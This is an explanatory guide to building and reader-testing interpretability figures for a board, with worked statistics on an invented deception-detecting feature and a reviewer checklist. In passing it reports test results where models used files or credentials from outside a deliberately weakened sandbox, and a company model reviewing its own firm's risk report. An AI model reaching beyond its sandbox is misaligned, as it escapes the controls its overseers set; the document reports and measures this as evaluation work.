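A comparison lets readers judge whether a number is high. Only 2% of all passages are deceitful, so a precision of 35% for the invented feature is better than it sounds on its own. The two numbers have to use the same criterion; otherwise, the table should put them in separate rows with a note.

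The interval prevents readers from ranking results that are effectively tied. Help Net Security reports that in tests of more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment) in 3.1% of cases, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. If each model faced 1,800 independent scenarios, the margin on the 3.1% is about 0.8 points. Mythos 5.2 did far better than Mythos 5.1, but its 0.2-point lead over Opus 5.5 is too small to show that it did better than that model.

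If a decision depends on a threshold, the table should also show where the threshold falls within the interval. thezvi discusses an estimate that AI had multiplied the pace of AI progress at Anthropic by 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. The estimate is below 2, but 32 of 100 repeats of the calculation came out at 2 or more, so it cannot establish whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic later declared the threshold met, based on what it expects from future models.

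A table for the invented feature might look like this.

| Question | Result | Compared with | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many firings are on passages that people judged deceitful? | 140 of 400 (35%) | 2% of all passages | 30% to 40% |
| On how many deceitful passages does it fire? | 140 of 200 (70%) | It fires on 4% of all passages | 64% to 76% |
| Does removing it reduce deceitful answers? | 45 of 500 without it (9%) | 60 of 500 with it (12%) | From a rise of 0.8 points to a fall of 6.8 |
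| Would other people judge the passages the same way? | Not tested | | |

A team will be tempted to cut the last two rows, which are also the most likely to stop a board from acting on the first two.

### Three questions for readers

The team should then test the page on people who resemble its audience. A useful test has three parts.

1. What follows from this figure? Readers answer in their own words, before they see any options that might put ideas in their heads.
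2. What does not follow? Readers sort statements into those the figure supports and those it does not. For Feature 2071, the false ones would include "The chatbot lied to customers" and "Without this feature, the chatbot would be more honest".
3. What will the network do next? Readers see new passages and predict which ones will activate the feature. They also say what the chatbot would write if researchers removed the feature. Since the team does not know this, the right answer is "I can't tell from this".

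The team should write the marking guide before anyone takes the test, and the people who mark the answers should not know which version each reader saw.

The test needs at least three versions of the report, all with the same text and caption. One has the real figure, one has no figure, and one has an uninformative figure with the same layout, made by drawing 25 passages at random from the corpus and moving the real figure's shading onto them. Comparing the first two versions shows whether the figure adds anything to the text. Comparing the first and third shows whether readers used the figure's contents or were merely reassured by a picture. Readers who saw the false shading should be told afterwards that it was false.

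Each reader should see only one version, because someone who has already answered questions about the chatbot's honesty knows what to look for in the second.

### Passing a test without understanding

The best argument for the uninformative figure comes from *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), which checked a task used in earlier studies. In that task, people see reference images that activate a unit most and least, and guess which of two new photographs will activate it strongly.

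The researchers replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 of 50,000. These contain little or no information about what the unit responds to, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 (interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (interval 51.3% to 55.9%).

Participants could do this because they still saw the least activating images. If those images showed corn, the photograph without corn was the better guess. Participants could work out what didn't activate the unit without knowing what it detected.

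The ResNet-50 result is solid, but the ViT-B/32 result is less certain than its interval suggests. The 1,840 trials came from 46 people, an average of 40 each, and the statistical test treated every trial as independent. If answers from the same person had a correlation of only 0.05, the interval would widen to about 49.6% to 57.6%, which includes chance-level accuracy.

Colin and colleagues find that subtracting baselines reverses the ranking of two models. In the earlier research, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 seem easier to interpret. But the ResNet-50 score is 23 points above its baseline, while the ViT-B/32 score is about 26 points above its own (27 in the paper). Subtraction is only one way to correct for a baseline. Another is to divide each gain by the largest gain possible. The ResNet-50 baseline was 60.0%, so people could gain at most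 40 points, and they gained 57.5% of that. For ViT-B/32, they gained 56.9% of a possible 46.4 points. By this measure the two models are practically tied, so it is safest to conclude that the raw scores do not support a ranking.

The test of Feature 2071 would have a similar flaw if the team chose its new passages at random from those that activate the feature and those that do not. Suppose readers see five of each and have to pick out the ones that activate it. They already know from the caption that the feature is active mostly on excuses for broken agreements. Such excuses occur in 60% of the passages that activate the feature and in fewer than 1% of the others. A reader who ignores the figure and picks every passage with an excuse will get about three of the five activating passages right and all five of the others, a score of 80%.

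A better set has 12 passages, three of each kind: active with an excuse, active without one, silent with one, and silent without one. Using the shortcut now gives a score of 50%. This set is harder than real use, and readers with the real figure may also score about 50%. If so, the figure doesn't help readers predict what the feature does any better than the caption alone, and the team could print only the caption to save the board time.

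For the rest of their study, Colin and colleagues removed the options. Participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to fire, or described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. As in earlier user studies, confidence did not indicate accuracy. Of six networks, participants were most confident about DINOv2, at 3.68, but it had the lowest click score, 71 compared with 86 for the best network, and the descriptions of its features agreed with each other least.

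Asking readers to describe what a figure shows and rate their confidence helps a team decide what to fix. The figure is unclear if readers disagree and are unsure, and misleading if they are confident but wrong. A misleading figure is worse for a board because members who are confident in their reading won't ask questions.

Colin and colleagues analysed only people who passed at least four of six practice trials and every attention check. Attention checks also make sense when testing a board figure. But excluding people who fail the practice questions would remove the readers who misunderstand, and the team needs to hear from them.

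### How many readers

Suppose 60% of people who read the page without the figure draw at least one wrong conclusion, and the team hopes that the figure will reduce this to 45%. The usual standard is 80% power, which means that if the fall is real, four in five such tests will detect it. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of readers for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55] / (0.60 − 0.45)² = 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225 ≈ 170.

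Testing three versions therefore takes about 510 readers. If the team compares the real figure with both of the others and wants to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%, it needs about 206 readers per version. The number needed also depends heavily on the size of the effect. About 40 readers per version would be enough to detect a fall from 60% to 30%, but detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take more than 1,500.

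A company board may have only ten members, so most of the readers will have to be substitutes. People with a similar education and no background in machine learning are a reasonable choice, but colleagues who work near the research team are not. The team should also draw several sets of passages with the same rule, because a single set could be unusually easy, just as a single feature can. When Colin and colleagues planned their study, they found that testing more features gave steadier results than repeating the same features with more people.

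Few teams will run a study of 510 people for one page, but ten readers can still help them find problems. If 20% of all readers would make a certain mistake, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will make it. For a mistake that 30% would make, the chance is 97%. Asking these readers to think aloud may also reveal problems the team had not imagined. For instance, a reader might take the row of unshaded passages for a printing error, or assume that the builder in the examples works for the company. After fixing these problems, the team needs ten new readers, because the first ten already know too much about the page.

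A test with ten readers is too small to measure how common a mistake is. If six of them make it, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 31% to 83%. If none do, the mistake could still be fairly common, since there is about a 6% chance that all ten readers will avoid an error that a quarter of people make. After a test of this size, it would be misleading to write "We tested the figure on readers and nobody misunderstood it."

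### A one-page check for the reviewer

The outsider who approves the title should also approve the whole page. For its August risk report, Anthropic gave part of this job to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes and began by disclosing the model's conflict of interest. Those three problems are the right ones to check for, and a model can search more files than any person, but a company's own model should not be the only reviewer of that company's evidence.

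A human reviewer can work through the following list with only the page and its method section.

1. Write the main claim in one sentence, with the name and version of the model. If you can't, return the page.
2. Underline the verbs. "Responds to" needs a comparison between inputs, and "uses" or "causes" needs an intervention.
3. Find out what the same analysis produced with a random network or shuffled labels.
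4. Look for the rule by which the team chose its examples, and for cases the feature missed.
5. Check that pictures side by side share a colour scale, and that the team states every threshold and how much it pruned.
6. Ask how well each feature label scored on examples the team did not use to write it.
7. For every percentage, find the denominator, criterion, comparison and interval. Cross out any trend whose criterion changed along the way.
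8. Find out who or what assigned the scores, and whether people checked a sample.
9. Look on the same page for what the model did in tests and for results that went against the claim.
10. Cover the text and write down what the picture suggests by itself. If that is wrong, the warning belongs inside the picture.
11. Ask what readers from outside the team got wrong, how many there were, and what a control group scored.
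12. Name the decision that would change if the figure turned out to be mistaken. If there is one, ask for a second kind of evidence before the board meets.
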